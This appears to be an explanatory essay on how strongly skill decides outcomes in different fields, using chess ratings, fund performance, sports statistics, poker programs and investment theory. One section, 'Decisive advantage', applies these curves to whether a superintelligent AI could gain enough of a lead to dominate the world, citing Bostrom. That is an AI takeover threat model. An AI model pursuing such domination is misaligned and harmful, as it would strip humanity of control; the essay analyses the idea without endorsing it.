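# Domains with steep and flat returns to cognitive skill

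## What steep and flat returns to skill are

Returns to cognitive skill are what a person, an organisation or a machine gains by thinking better, such as by seeing more in a position, forecasting more accurately or planning further ahead. In some activities a modest edge in skill makes success nearly certain, while in others luck, opponents and outside events keep even a much more skilled side from winning reliably.

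Chess is the usual example of near-certainty. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* considers a grandmaster with an Elo rating of 2650 playing a decent club player rated 1900. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected score.) The grandmaster's expected score is 100%, so a win adds nothing to the grandmaster's rating, while a draw lowers it by five points and a loss by ten. The 100% is a rounded figure from the official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, which gives the favourite an expected score of 0.99 for leads of 620 to 735 points and 1.0 for larger leads. Upsets do happen when the gap is this large, but a club player could go a lifetime without causing one.

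Professionals who pick the shares of large American companies are trained, well paid and supported by research staff. Their natural benchmark is an index such as the S&P 500, which is little more than a list of big companies whose shares anyone can buy together cheaply. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of actively managed large-company funds did worse than the index in the first half of 2026, even though conditions seemed to favour them. In all of 2025, 79% did worse.

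The comparison slightly favors chess, because the grandmaster faces one weaker person, while the fund manager faces prices that thousands of other professionals have already helped to set. Even so, the contrast is large, and a definition of steep and flat returns has to work for both cases despite their differences.

### The curve from skill to outcome

The return to skill is how much the expected outcome changes as skill increases, with everything else, such as the opponents, money and rules, held fixed. Returns are steep where a small increase in skill greatly increases the chance or size of success, and flat where even a large increase changes the outcome little. If E(s) is the expected outcome at skill level s, the return between levels a and b is [E(b) − E(a)] / (b − a), which is the slope between those levels on a graph of expected outcome against skill.

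Returns to skill can be steep over one range and flat over another, so a claim about steepness means little without a range. In FIDE's table, going from level with an opponent to 200 rating points ahead raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.76. The next 200 points add 0.16 and the 200 after that add 0.06, leaving only about 0.02 to gain. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* describes the same S-shaped curve and notes that a favourite with a lead of 500 or 600 points would still probably concede a draw somewhere in ten or twenty games. Returns to skill in chess are therefore steep between near-equals and almost flat between a grandmaster and a beginner, because more skill can barely raise the grandmaster's expected score.

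The fund manager's curve looks flat for a different reason. Much better results are possible, but extra skill does not obviously produce them. Anyone who argues that more intelligence "would not help" in some field ought to say whether they mean that there is little room to improve or that results depend largely on chance, because we should expect very different things in the two cases.

Elo points are calculated from results, so the curve would have much the same shape in any game that used them. Chess is a steep domain because ordinary differences in talent and study spread people so widely along the scale. FIDE's list begins at 1400, and its rules make special provision for players above 2700.

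### Winning, variation and reward

People who ask how much skill matters in a field may mean how likely the better side is to win a contest, how much of the variation in results skill explains, or how large a reward skill brings. A field can rank very high on one of these measures and very low on another.

Suppose that each player's result is the sum of skill and luck, and that among the current players skill has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 3 and luck one of 4. If skill and luck are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so skill explains 9 parts in 25 of the variation, or 36%. Now suppose better coaching improves everyone and reduces the standard deviation of skill to 1.5. Skill then explains only 2.25 parts in 18.25, or about 12%, because the players have become more alike. The contest is no more random than before, since a player who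 is 3 points better than an opponent still wins exactly as often, roughly 70% of the time if luck follows a bell curve.

Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist who wrote *The Success Equation* (2012), calls this the paradox of skill: as skill improves, luck matters more in deciding who comes out on top. In an early 2013 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credits the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no major-league player had batted above .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould's answer was that wider recruitment and better training had improved everyone, and that the gap between the best and the average had narrowed.

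Mauboussin sees the same narrowing in investing and in business. If he is right, the poor record of fund managers is weaker evidence of flat returns than it first appears. It shows that the differences among today's managers matter little, but it can't show how someone far outside their range of skill would do, because the data include no one like that.

Rewards also mislead, because a small difference in skill can bring a large difference in income. The standard source is "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, Rosen observed that first-rank performers have very large incomes and earn substantially more than second-rank performers, even though most consumers would struggle to detect more than minor differences between them. The article's example is a year in which the band U2 earned $69 million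 and Aerosmith earned $25 million, but few people would consider U2 nearly three times as good.

Rosen's explanation is that listeners do not regard two fairly good performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that a recording can reach another million people at almost no extra cost. Without recordings, a singer who is slightly better than a rival fills the same size of hall and perhaps charges slightly more. With recordings, the slightly better singer could sell to everybody, in the limiting case where all listeners agree on who is better and both singers charge the same price. Technology that widens the market therefore increases the gap in income even though the gap in talent has not changed.

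Luck plays no part in Rosen's account, where the better performer earns more, but enormous pay doesn't imply enormous superiority. If Rosen's description of consumers is right, a stranger who heard the two singers might pick the better one only slightly more often than chance. The return to skill is then steep if the outcome is income and nearly flat if the outcome is winning a blind comparison.

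### Mauboussin's continuum

Mauboussin's skill–luck continuum arranges activities along a line from pure luck to pure skill. Roulette sits at the luck end and running races at the skill end. In between, according to a review of *The Success Equation* (2017) in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, ice hockey has a large component of luck, while basketball is mainly a matter of skill.

Mauboussin defines luck as something that happens to a person or an organisation, can be good or bad, and occurs where one could reasonably have expected a different outcome. More simply, luck is whatever lies outside one's control. On this view, the saying that people make their own luck misuses the word, because hard work and persistence are within a person's control and so count as skill.

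Mauboussin suggests checking whether an activity involves any skill by asking whether one can lose on purpose. A chess player can give away the queen, but a roulette player who wants to lose a bet on red can only hope for black. This test doesn't measure how much skill is involved. strategy+business' *Skill or Luck?* explains that Mauboussin uses the correlation between cause and effect for that. A good process usually brings a good result when the correlation is strong, but only does so over time when it is weak.

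One such correlation is between the same person's results in successive periods. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* reports that none of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2022 stayed there for both of the next two years. Chance alone would have kept about 6.25% of them there (a quarter of a quarter). The shortfall probably reflects which kinds of share were in favour in those years more than the managers' ability, and three years is a short window. Even so, chess rankings do not turn over this completely.

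In an interview with Benz (2013), *How Much Luck in Investing Success?*, Mauboussin applies the losing test to investing. It is hard to build a portfolio that beats a benchmark, and it is also hard, under the same constraints, to build one that does much worse. He therefore places investing toward the luck side, but not at the very end, because research finds real differences in skill among managers. Those differences show more clearly over longer periods, but the good managers are hard to identify in advance.

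In the same interview, Mauboussin says that the average individual investor earns only about 50% to 60% of the market's return, mostly because of buying after prices have risen and selling after they have fallen. This seems to conflict with the test, since many people apparently do much worse than the benchmark without trying to. The figure and the test are consistent if the returns to skill in investing flatten as skill increases, so that a beginner gains a great deal by learning not to sell in a panic but an expert gains very little from further refinement. Placing investing at a single point on a line from luck to skill cannot show this change in returns.

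A field's position on the continuum also depends on who is competing. By FIDE's table, a player rated 50 points above their opponent has an expected score of 0.57 in a single game. Someone who had only watched tournaments between players that closely matched might well put chess near hockey. The continuum is a good guide to how far skill sorts the people who currently compete in a field, but it is much less certain what greater skill than theirs could do there.

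### Skill apart from money, allies and position

Cognitive skill here means the ability to get better results from the same information and the same means. Chess isolates it well because both players start with the same pieces, and almost the only inequality is who plays white. Hardly any other domain separates skill from other advantages this well. An incumbent may win an election partly because holding office helped, and a general may win a battle because his army had more guns.

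Warren Buffett is the investor people most often cite as proof of skill in markets. *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) puts the Sharpe ratio of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, at 0.79. This ratio is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of the return. No American share with more than thirty years of trading between 1926 and 2011 had a higher one. Even so, Buffett's record is far less dominant than a chess grandmaster's. If yearly returns followed a bell curve, a ratio of 0.79 would mean beating the safe asset in roughly four years out of five, compared with about two in three for the stock market as a whole.

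Buffett's wealth also rests on borrowed money. Frazzini and colleagues estimate Berkshire's leverage at about 1.7 to 1, meaning $1.70 of investments for each dollar of its own capital. If a set of shares returns 10% in a year when borrowing costs 4%, an investor without debt earns 10%, while one with leverage of 1.7 earns 1.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 4, or 14.2%. Both investors show the same judgement about which shares to buy, and the extra 4.2 points come from being able to borrow, which also adds risk.

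Even the judgement partly followed a recipe. Berkshire's excess return is no longer statistically significant once Frazzini and colleagues account for two known patterns in share prices, one favouring low-risk shares and the other favouring high-quality companies. Choosing this recipe early and keeping to it for decades may well have taken skill. But a rival who copied it without borrowing would have made much less money, and a historian who looked only at the two fortunes would have mistaken the effect of borrowing for a difference in intelligence.

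### Decisive advantage

The shape of these curves matters for artificial intelligence because people use them to predict what a system much smarter than any human could do. Some infer from chess, where programs overtook the best players long ago, that such a system would succeed at whatever it tried. Others infer from politics and business, where clever people often lose, that it would not. Both groups extrapolate from a familiar field to unfamiliar ones, and from human skill levels to levels far beyond them.

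The two sides usually disagree about whether superior skill could lead to control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means big enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as such an advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because only a ruler has to withstand present and future attacks. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

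The shorter term, decisive advantage, covers any lead large enough for its holder to impose an outcome on all rivals together. Controlling the strongest armies might be enough, even without owning most of the world's economy. The advantage must be relative, meaning a lead over others, so if opposing sides have equally brilliant systems, neither may be able to dictate anything. The holder must also be able to prevail against rivals who combine their resources, which a chess grandmaster never has to do, because club players face him one at a time and cannot pool their pieces.

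## How to measure the share of skill and luck in a contest

Sports and games are the easiest place to measure how far skill decides results, because their rules stay fixed and somebody records every score. One method is to estimate each competitor's strength from who beat whom, then see how quickly the win rate rises with strength. Another is to compare a league's final table with the table that coin tosses would produce.

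### Ratings and win rates

The expected score in the Elo system counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player who leads by D points, it is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These are odds of about 1.8 to 1, 3.2 to 1 and 10 to 1, and doubling the lead squares the odds. FIDE's official table follows a slightly different curve, so it rounds to 100% for the 2650 grandmaster against the 1900 club player, while the formula gives 98.7%.

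The ratings come from the same formula. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, set at 10 for top players. A player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. A rating that is too low therefore tends to rise until the player's results match the expected scores.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the same idea without the chess scale. (Ernst Zermelo had found it in 1929, but they didn't know that.) Each competitor has a score s, and the chance that competitor i beats competitor j is

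P = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Statisticians look for the scores that make the recorded results most likely. One unit of s corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Both formulas make the strong assumption that one number per competitor is enough to predict the odds. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then both formulas predict that A beats C at 9 to 1, even if C's style gives A trouble. In both, the stronger competitor's predicted win rate also approaches 100% as their lead grows, which is reasonable for chess but wrong for a game that depends partly on dice.

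### Adding luck to the formula

The physicists Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, extended the Bradley–Terry formula with two more numbers. The luck parameter, α, is the share of contests that a coin toss decides, and in the rest skill works as before. The depth of competition, β, sets how fast the win rate rises with the gap in scores. The chance of winning with a lead of s becomes

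P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

If α is 0.2, a fifth of the contests are coin tosses. Even a perfect player loses half of those, so nobody can win more than 90% of the time, and a hopeless player still wins 10%. Raising β doesn't affect this ceiling, but it makes the curve steeper in the middle, so a smaller lead gets a player near it.

To measure depth, Jerdee and Newman fix the scale so that a typical pair of competitors is one unit of s apart. They define a level as the gap at which the better side wins 73% of contests when α is zero. They chose 73%, the value of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), so that β equals the number of levels between the typical pair.

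They then fitted the formula to fifteen sets of records, nine of which appear below. The last column is the win rate that their two estimates imply for the better side of a typical pair.

| Contest | Depth (β) | Luck (α) | Better side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
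| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| High-school friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Business-school hiring | 4.36 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Captive mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Captive hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

A pupil "wins" when another pupil names them as a friend and they don't name that pupil back. A business school wins when another school hires one of its doctoral graduates. An animal wins when it dominates another in an encounter.

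All the sports and games are shallow, and the social hierarchies are much deeper. Jerdee and Newman think this is because people arrange sport to be exciting, and a match with an obvious winner is dull. The University of Michigan's *‘Shallow’ sports and ‘deep’ social hierarchies* also compares sports with chickens, whose pecking order is about 20 levels deep and isn't organized to keep contests close.

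The luck estimates need more care because α can't be negative, so an average over its plausible values will be above zero even when the true value is zero. Chess has an estimated α of 0.07 even though its rules contain no chance. Its plausible range includes zero, as the ranges for the sports and games generally do. The table therefore gives little reason to believe that a perfect basketball or tennis player would face a ceiling.

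The evidence for luck is often much stronger in social hierarchies. It is clearest in mice, where luck is equivalent to deciding one encounter in four by a coin toss. When Jerdee and Newman leave luck out of the formula, the depth of the mouse hierarchy falls from 26.5 to 2.1, close to the depth for soccer. Fitting only the slope can therefore make a very steep hierarchy with frequent upsets look shallow. Jerdee and Newman suggest that some luck is to be expected, since an animal with no chance of winning would have no reason to compete. Their counterexample is academic hiring, where lower-ranked departments hire from higher-ranked ones but the reverse rarely happens.

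Jerdee and Newman tested the model by hiding a fifth of the results, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. It did at least as well as the other methods in their main comparison, although for sports a version without luck was about as good. In the later version of the paper, they add that a rival model did better on four of the animal groups. That model allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, so a single number per competitor may not be enough for those groups.

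### Why soccer comes out deeper than chess

Jerdee and Newman chose the phrase "depth of competition" because β depends on who is competing as well as on the game they play. If β measured the game alone, soccer's 1.73 against 1.17 for chess would look absurd.

Jerdee and Newman's soccer records cover national teams, and qualifying tournaments regularly match a country like Germany against one like San Marino. Their chess records come from the website Lichess and include only players with at least 200 games, so complete beginners are missing. Chess sites also tend to pair people of similar strength. The sample has 7,007 games among 917 players, or about fifteen games each. Probably few of those games matched a very strong player against a very weak one.

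They also removed draws from both sets of records, which exaggerates the gap between the two sides. A team that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has an expected score of 65%, but without the draws it wins 71% of the time. This affects both soccer and chess, so it helps explain why both rank as deeper than basketball, but it is less useful for explaining why soccer ranks above chess.

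An older measure shows how much the choice of players matters. William Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, proposed a "complexity number", which The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) explains. The complexity number is the number of steps from the best player in the world down to an absolute beginner, where the player at each step beats the next one 75% of the time.

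Chess ratings run from a theoretical zero to about 2800, and a player needs a lead of roughly 200 points to win 75% of the time, so Robertie counts 14 steps of skill in chess. He counts 40 for Go, 10 for Scrabble, and 8 each for backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em poker. Jerdee and Newman use slightly smaller levels, so Robertie's 14 steps for chess would equal about 16 of theirs. The best and worst players in their chess sample are only 4.2 levels apart, so the sample leaves out most of the range of skill. Their soccer teams span 5.0 levels.

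Robertie's numbers are rough. He had real experience of only chess, backgammon and hold'em, and a version of the same list in Bray's newspaper column, *Backgammon*, puts poker at 10. The answer also depends on what counts as one contest. Robertie uses contests of four or five hours, which for backgammon means a match to 25 points. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* argues that a ten-game chess match would then be "deeper" than chess, although it requires the same knowledge.

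Jerdee and Newman raise a different objection, that the distance from best to worst grows as more people enter the sample. Their measure, β, avoids this problem by comparing a typical pair of players, but it makes chess look shallow whenever opponents are similar in skill. Robertie's number is closer to what most people mean by a deep game, while β is better for predicting how one-sided a particular league will be.

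### Subtracting chance from a league table

The second approach doesn't need to know who beat whom. It takes the earlier sum of skill and luck and works backwards, using variances (squared standard deviations):

skill variance = observed variance − chance variance

Baseball analysts use this method to estimate how good a team really is. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) quotes the instructions that one of them, Tom Tango, has often given. The chance variance is the variance a league would have if coin tosses decided every game.

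In an NBA season, each team plays 82 games. If coin tosses decided them, a team would win 41 on average, with a variance of 82 × ½ × ½ = 20.5, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 wins. If the actual totals have a standard deviation of 13 wins, so that roughly two-thirds of the teams finish with between 28 and 54, the observed variance is 13² = 169. Subtracting 20.5 leaves 148.5 for skill, and luck's share of the variance is 20.5/169, or 12%.

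That matches Mauboussin's figure for basketball. He puts the share of luck in hockey at 53%, according to Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin, Interview No. 4*. Hockey teams also play 82 games, so coin tosses would give their win totals the same standard deviation of 4.5 wins. A luck share of 53% implies that the standard deviation of their actual totals is about 6 wins, less than half of basketball's.

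These shares help estimate how much of a good season will last. *How to separate luck and skill*, a set of notes on Mauboussin's book, suggests starting from the league average and adding the team's lead over it, multiplied by the share due to skill. For a basketball team with 60 wins, the result is 41 + 0.88 × 19, or about 58 wins. For a hockey team with 60 wins, it is 41 + 0.47 × 19, or about 50, so roughly half of the hockey team's lead was probably luck.

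Rank (2024), in *Why does luck play such a big role in hockey games?*, attributes the difference mainly to the amount of scoring. An NBA team may make 35 or more baskets in a game, while a hockey team may score only once or twice, and the puck often bounces off a skate or a stick on its way to the goal. This explanation is plausible, but the subtraction can't confirm it, because hockey teams that were closer in ability would produce the same narrow spread in the standings, as the paradox of skill implies.

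Luck's share also falls as teams play more games. In *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman looked at teams after 30 games. Their winning percentages had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, compared with the 9 expected if coin tosses had decided the games. Squaring the ratio gives 4, so the total variance is four times the variance from luck. Subtracting luck's part leaves a ratio of skill to luck of 3 to 1, or a luck share of about 25%. Gelman suggests that skill is four times as important as luck, but he doesn't subtract luck's part from the total. In this kind of league, luck's share is thus a quarter after 30 games and an eighth after 82.

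This makes comparisons between sports unreliable. *The Role of Skill vs Luck in Team Sport Winning* finds a luck share of 27% in the 38-game season of English soccer's Premier League. The observed standard deviation is 15.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce 8.1. If the same teams played 82 games, as NBA teams do, the chance part would shrink and luck's share would fall to about 15%. Most of the apparent difference between soccer and basketball therefore comes from the length of the season.

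What remains after subtracting skill can include more than luck. Gelman gives the example of a team that wins by devising a plan for one particular opponent. The plan takes skill, but a model with one strength per team would count its effect as error. A league table can also be more even than coin tosses would make it. *Luck is hard to beat* (2017) describes a skill coefficient, which is the observed variance minus the chance variance, divided by the observed variance. In such a league the coefficient is negative. A share of skill can't be negative, so something other than chance must be evening out the results.

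Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Ludometrics*, define luck relative to the variation in skill within a given population, so the same game can involve more luck for one group of players than for another. They argue against limiting the word to what lies outside any player's control, as Mauboussin does. Their definition fits what the subtraction measures. Mauboussin doesn't claim much precision. In *The Success Equation*, he presents the attempt to measure skill and luck as an aid to better decisions and warns about small samples and activities that change over time.

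### Chess with coin tosses

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a game is one of skill or chance. German law treats poker as a game of chance and the card game skat as a game of skill, and the category affects whether people may play a game for money. In "Measuring skill and chance in games", which Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) summarises, the economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler tried to find the halfway point between skill and chance.

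The more a game depends on skill, the further apart its players' Elo-style ratings end up. In a study of more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, the standard deviation of these ratings was over 170 points for chess and no more than 30 for poker and skat. By the Elo formula, a player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent can expect to score about 73% in chess, but only about 54% in poker or skat.

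Replacing every other chess result with a coin toss, to simulate a game that is half luck, lowered the standard deviation of the ratings to 45. Poker and skat both have lower standard deviations than that, so on this test both are more than half luck, and the law's distinction between them has little support.

The benchmark is clever because everyone can agree that chess is half chance when a coin toss decides every other game. But it fixes only the amount of luck, not how much the players differ in ability. Any game, including chess, would fail the test if its players were equally good. In a follow-up on poker, Lambrecht finds that ratings are closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes. Faster play may well leave less room for skill, but higher stakes don't make the cards more random. The likelier explanation is that weak players avoid expensive tables, which would make poker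 look most like a lottery where the best players sit. *Beyond Chance?*, a study of online poker, points out that the result also depends on how many hands make up a game.

### Competitors outside the data

Like the fund managers' records, these measures can't show how a competitor far better than anyone in the data would do.

Consider two invented games. The first has no luck and a depth of 1. The second has a depth of 2, but coin tosses decide half the contests. A side that leads by half a unit of s wins about 62% of the time in either game. With a lead of one unit, it wins 73% of the time in the first game and 69% in the second. The games look very different only when the lead reaches three units, where the win rates are 95% and 75%. With larger leads, the rate keeps rising towards 100% in the first game but can never pass 75% in the second. People who had seen only close contests might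 not be able to tell which game they were watching, although the difference would matter a great deal to a much stronger newcomer.

Jerdee and Newman give the same reason for their imprecise estimates of luck in sport. If the chance of winning rises only slowly with skill among near-equals, the cause could be a lot of luck or little depth. Badly mismatched contests would tell the two apart, but they are rare. At their central estimate for basketball, α = 0.13, even a perfect team would win about 77 of 82 games. If α is zero, which their results don't rule out, a good enough team would win all 82.

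Subtracting variances is even less informative about how a vastly better team would perform. Hockey's luck share would be 53% whether such a team would win 70% of its games or 99%, because no such team has ever been in the data.

A single player's record can show how little luck matters in a game. Marion Tinsley, whom *The Success Equation* describes as the greatest checkers player in the world, lost only seven games in 45 years, two of them to a computer program called Chinook. He would have lost far more often if chance decided even a modest share of games. Yet Robertie gives checkers the same complexity number as backgammon, where every turn starts with a roll of the dice.

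Robertie's scale also stops at the best living player, and he notes that people's ability to understand a game limits the number of steps even in Go and chess. The strongest Go players were still human when he gave the game 40 steps in 2014, and nobody could tell from that count how many more steps a machine might add.

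## How small advantages add up over many rounds

Luck accounts for less of the difference between NBA teams' records as the season goes on, even though the game stays the same. This is also true of other contests with repeated rounds. A competitor with a small edge can have little more than an even chance of winning a short contest but be nearly certain to win a long one, so how steeply returns rise with skill depends on the number of rounds as well as the activity.

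The tennis player Roger Federer told graduates in a speech that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth, 2024). If a match were simply 120 separate points and whoever won more of them won the match, a player with a 54% chance on each point would win about 81% of matches. Real tennis scoring is more complicated, and Federer's 54% mixes easy opponents with hard ones, but a small edge per point is enough to produce a record like his.

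### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose that one side has a probability p of winning each round and that the rounds are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. After n rounds, that side's expected lead (wins minus losses) is n(2p − 1). Luck gives the lead a standard deviation close to √n when p is near one half. The expected lead therefore grows faster than luck does, and the ratio between them is

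z ≈ (2p − 1) × √n

A side that wins each round with probability p needs about 2.7 / (2p − 1)² rounds to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. The formula uses a z of 1.645, which corresponds to 95% on a bell curve. It gives 270 rounds when p is 55% and roughly 6,800 when p is 51%. The table shows the chance of finishing ahead after different numbers of rounds, counting a tie as half a win.

| Chance per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Rounds needed for 95% |
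|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% | about 6,800 |
| 55% | 62% | 84% | over 99.9% | about 270 |
| 60% | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% | about 65 |

Raising a side's chance of winning each round from 51% to 55% adds 10 percentage points to its chance of being ahead after 10 rounds, and 26 points after 100. After 10,000 rounds it adds only about 2 points, because a side with a 51% chance per round is already almost sure to be ahead. Returns to skill can be flat because a contest is too short for the better side to build a reliable lead, or because it is so long that a tiny edge is enough.

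### Gwern's argument

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this kind of accumulation to answer an argument against very powerful AI. Many problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far better thinker could solve only slightly larger ones, and critics conclude that the thinker would gain only slightly. One of the essay's several replies is that a slight advantage at a task can have large consequences, especially in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and choosing slightly better moves throughout a chess game leads to almost certain victory.

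Some advantages multiply. If a scientist's output is the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity, being 10% better at each raises output by 33%. Small differences in reliability also matter in a long task that a single mistake would ruin. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

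Gwern gives the example of a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, and the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3358. Under the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score is 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win at least three of five games about 99.8% of the time.

The calculation treats an expected score as a probability of winning and so ignores draws. Suppose Komodo won 88% of the games and drew the other 12%. Its expected score would still be 94%, but it would fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. In this example, ignoring draws overstates Komodo's chance of winning a game but slightly understates its chance of winning the match.

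A bigger weakness is that 94% is already a large advantage. A five-game match is too short to show how a slight edge adds up, since it would raise a 55% chance of winning each game only to a 59% chance of winning the match. Gwern's general claim is sound for long series of decisions. He gives the example of human intelligence, which has little to do with how any particular day's decision turns out but has benefits that accumulate over a lifetime.

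### Poker, by the hand and by the thousand

Poker is a harder test than chess because good players can lose to bad cards. The online study *Beyond Chance?* ranked players by their results over six months, then simulated contests between the best 1% and the worst 1% by drawing at random from the hands each group played in the next six months. The better players were behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. These figures closely follow the square-root rule, which predicts the 4% at 10,000 hands almost exactly from the result at 1,000.

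*Beyond Chance?* considers skill to outweigh luck once the better group is ahead three-quarters of the time, which took about 1,500 hands. The best and worst tenths of players are closer together, and comparing them raises the number to about 6,500. Half the accounts in the data had played 71 hands or fewer at the recorded stakes, so a typical player's winnings there reveal very little about the player.

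The deal accounts for only part of the unpredictability of a single poker hand. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) examined hands between professionals and DeepStack, a poker program, and found that chance events had very little influence on a player's expected profit per hand, relative to the total variation in profit. The rest of the variation need not be skill, because good players also make hands unpredictable by deliberately varying their bets and bluffs.

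Establishing an edge in poker can take many hands. In January 2017, a program named Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for 20 days against four leading professionals who specialized in the game. After 120,000 hands it led by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is about $15 a hand, in a game where each player starts every hand with $20,000.

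Brown and Sandholm, who developed Libratus, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). They give a p-value of 0.0002, which means that equally good players would very rarely produce so large a margin by luck. That value implies that the typical swing on a single hand was nearly a hundred times the average margin. Libratus therefore had little better than an even chance of winning money on any particular hand, and needed roughly 25,000 hands for a 95% chance of being ahead.

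A long match also gives the losing side time to find weaknesses. Libratus computed replies overnight to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that its prepared strategy covered only approximately. If the professionals had found a lasting flaw, playing more hands could have reduced Libratus's lead.

Pluribus, a 2019 program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played six-player poker. In one experiment, described by Carnegie Mellon, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. They lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015.

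These margins include a statistical correction that removes part of the luck. Without it, 10,000 hands would have been much weaker evidence. Even with the correction, Ferguson lost 25 thousandths with a standard error of 20, so his loss could plausibly have been bad luck.

### Grinold's law

Investors have their own version of the square-root rule, which Richard Grinold published in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management:

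performance = accuracy × √(number of independent bets)

Performance here is the information ratio, the return above a benchmark divided by the risk taken to earn it. Accuracy is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and what happens. *The Future of Investment Management*, a book from the CFA Institute Research Foundation (2018), rates an accuracy of 0.05 as good and 0.10 as great. Even an investor with great accuracy gets the direction right only about 53% of the time.

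The book compares a stock picker who has an accuracy of 0.05 and makes 2,000 independent bets a year with a market timer who has an accuracy of 0.10 but makes only four. Under the law, the stock picker's ratio is 0.05 × √2,000, or 2.24, and the timer's is 0.10 × √4, or 0.20. Practical limits, such as being unable to bet against shares, reduce these to 0.78 and 0.12. If returns follow a bell curve, the stock picker beats the benchmark in about 78% of years and the timer in about 55%, even though the timer's forecasts are twice as accurate.

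A casino's small advantage also produces a more reliable profit over many bets. On an American roulette wheel, the casino wins 52.6% of the spins on which customers bet on even numbers. If customers pooled $2.5 million for a single spin, the casino would have a 47.4% chance of losing that amount. If they instead made 100,000 bets of $25, it would almost always keep between 4.5% and 5.9% of the money.

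The law takes an investor's accuracy as given, and most funds' performance against their index is a reason to doubt that many investors are very accurate. But it explains why a real advantage could be nearly worthless to someone who can use it only once a year, yet valuable if it can be used thousands of times.

### When more rounds don't help

Wars and elections usually have too few rounds for a small advantage to add up. American presidential elections take place every four years, so a party with a 55% chance in each would need 270 elections, or 1,080 years, to have a 95% chance of winning more than it lost. The thousands of smaller decisions within a campaign or a war can't be counted as separate rounds, because their results are not independent. A weak economy affects a candidate's prospects in every district, and a shortage of shells affects every battalion.

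This kind of dependence can limit how often the favored side wins a series, however many rounds are played. Suppose a side's chance of winning a round averages 55% across series, but some shared condition sets the actual chance at the start of each series, and that chance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The actual chance is below 50% in about 16% of series. Playing more rounds makes defeat in those series more certain, so the side can never finish ahead more than about 84% of the time.

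Investors make a similar mistake when they count every share they own as a separate bet. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, warns that this usually overstates the expected information ratio. A fund that buys shares in fifty oil companies has largely made one bet on oil. Menchero also describes how Ding and Martin allowed for shared risk and found that the information ratio can't exceed average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy from one period to the next. If the stock picker's accuracy averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the limit is 0.5, however many shares the picker follows.

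An edge is also useless to someone who has gone broke. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. The players knew from the start that the payout was capped, but they learned the cap, $250, only if they placed a bet that could take them to it.

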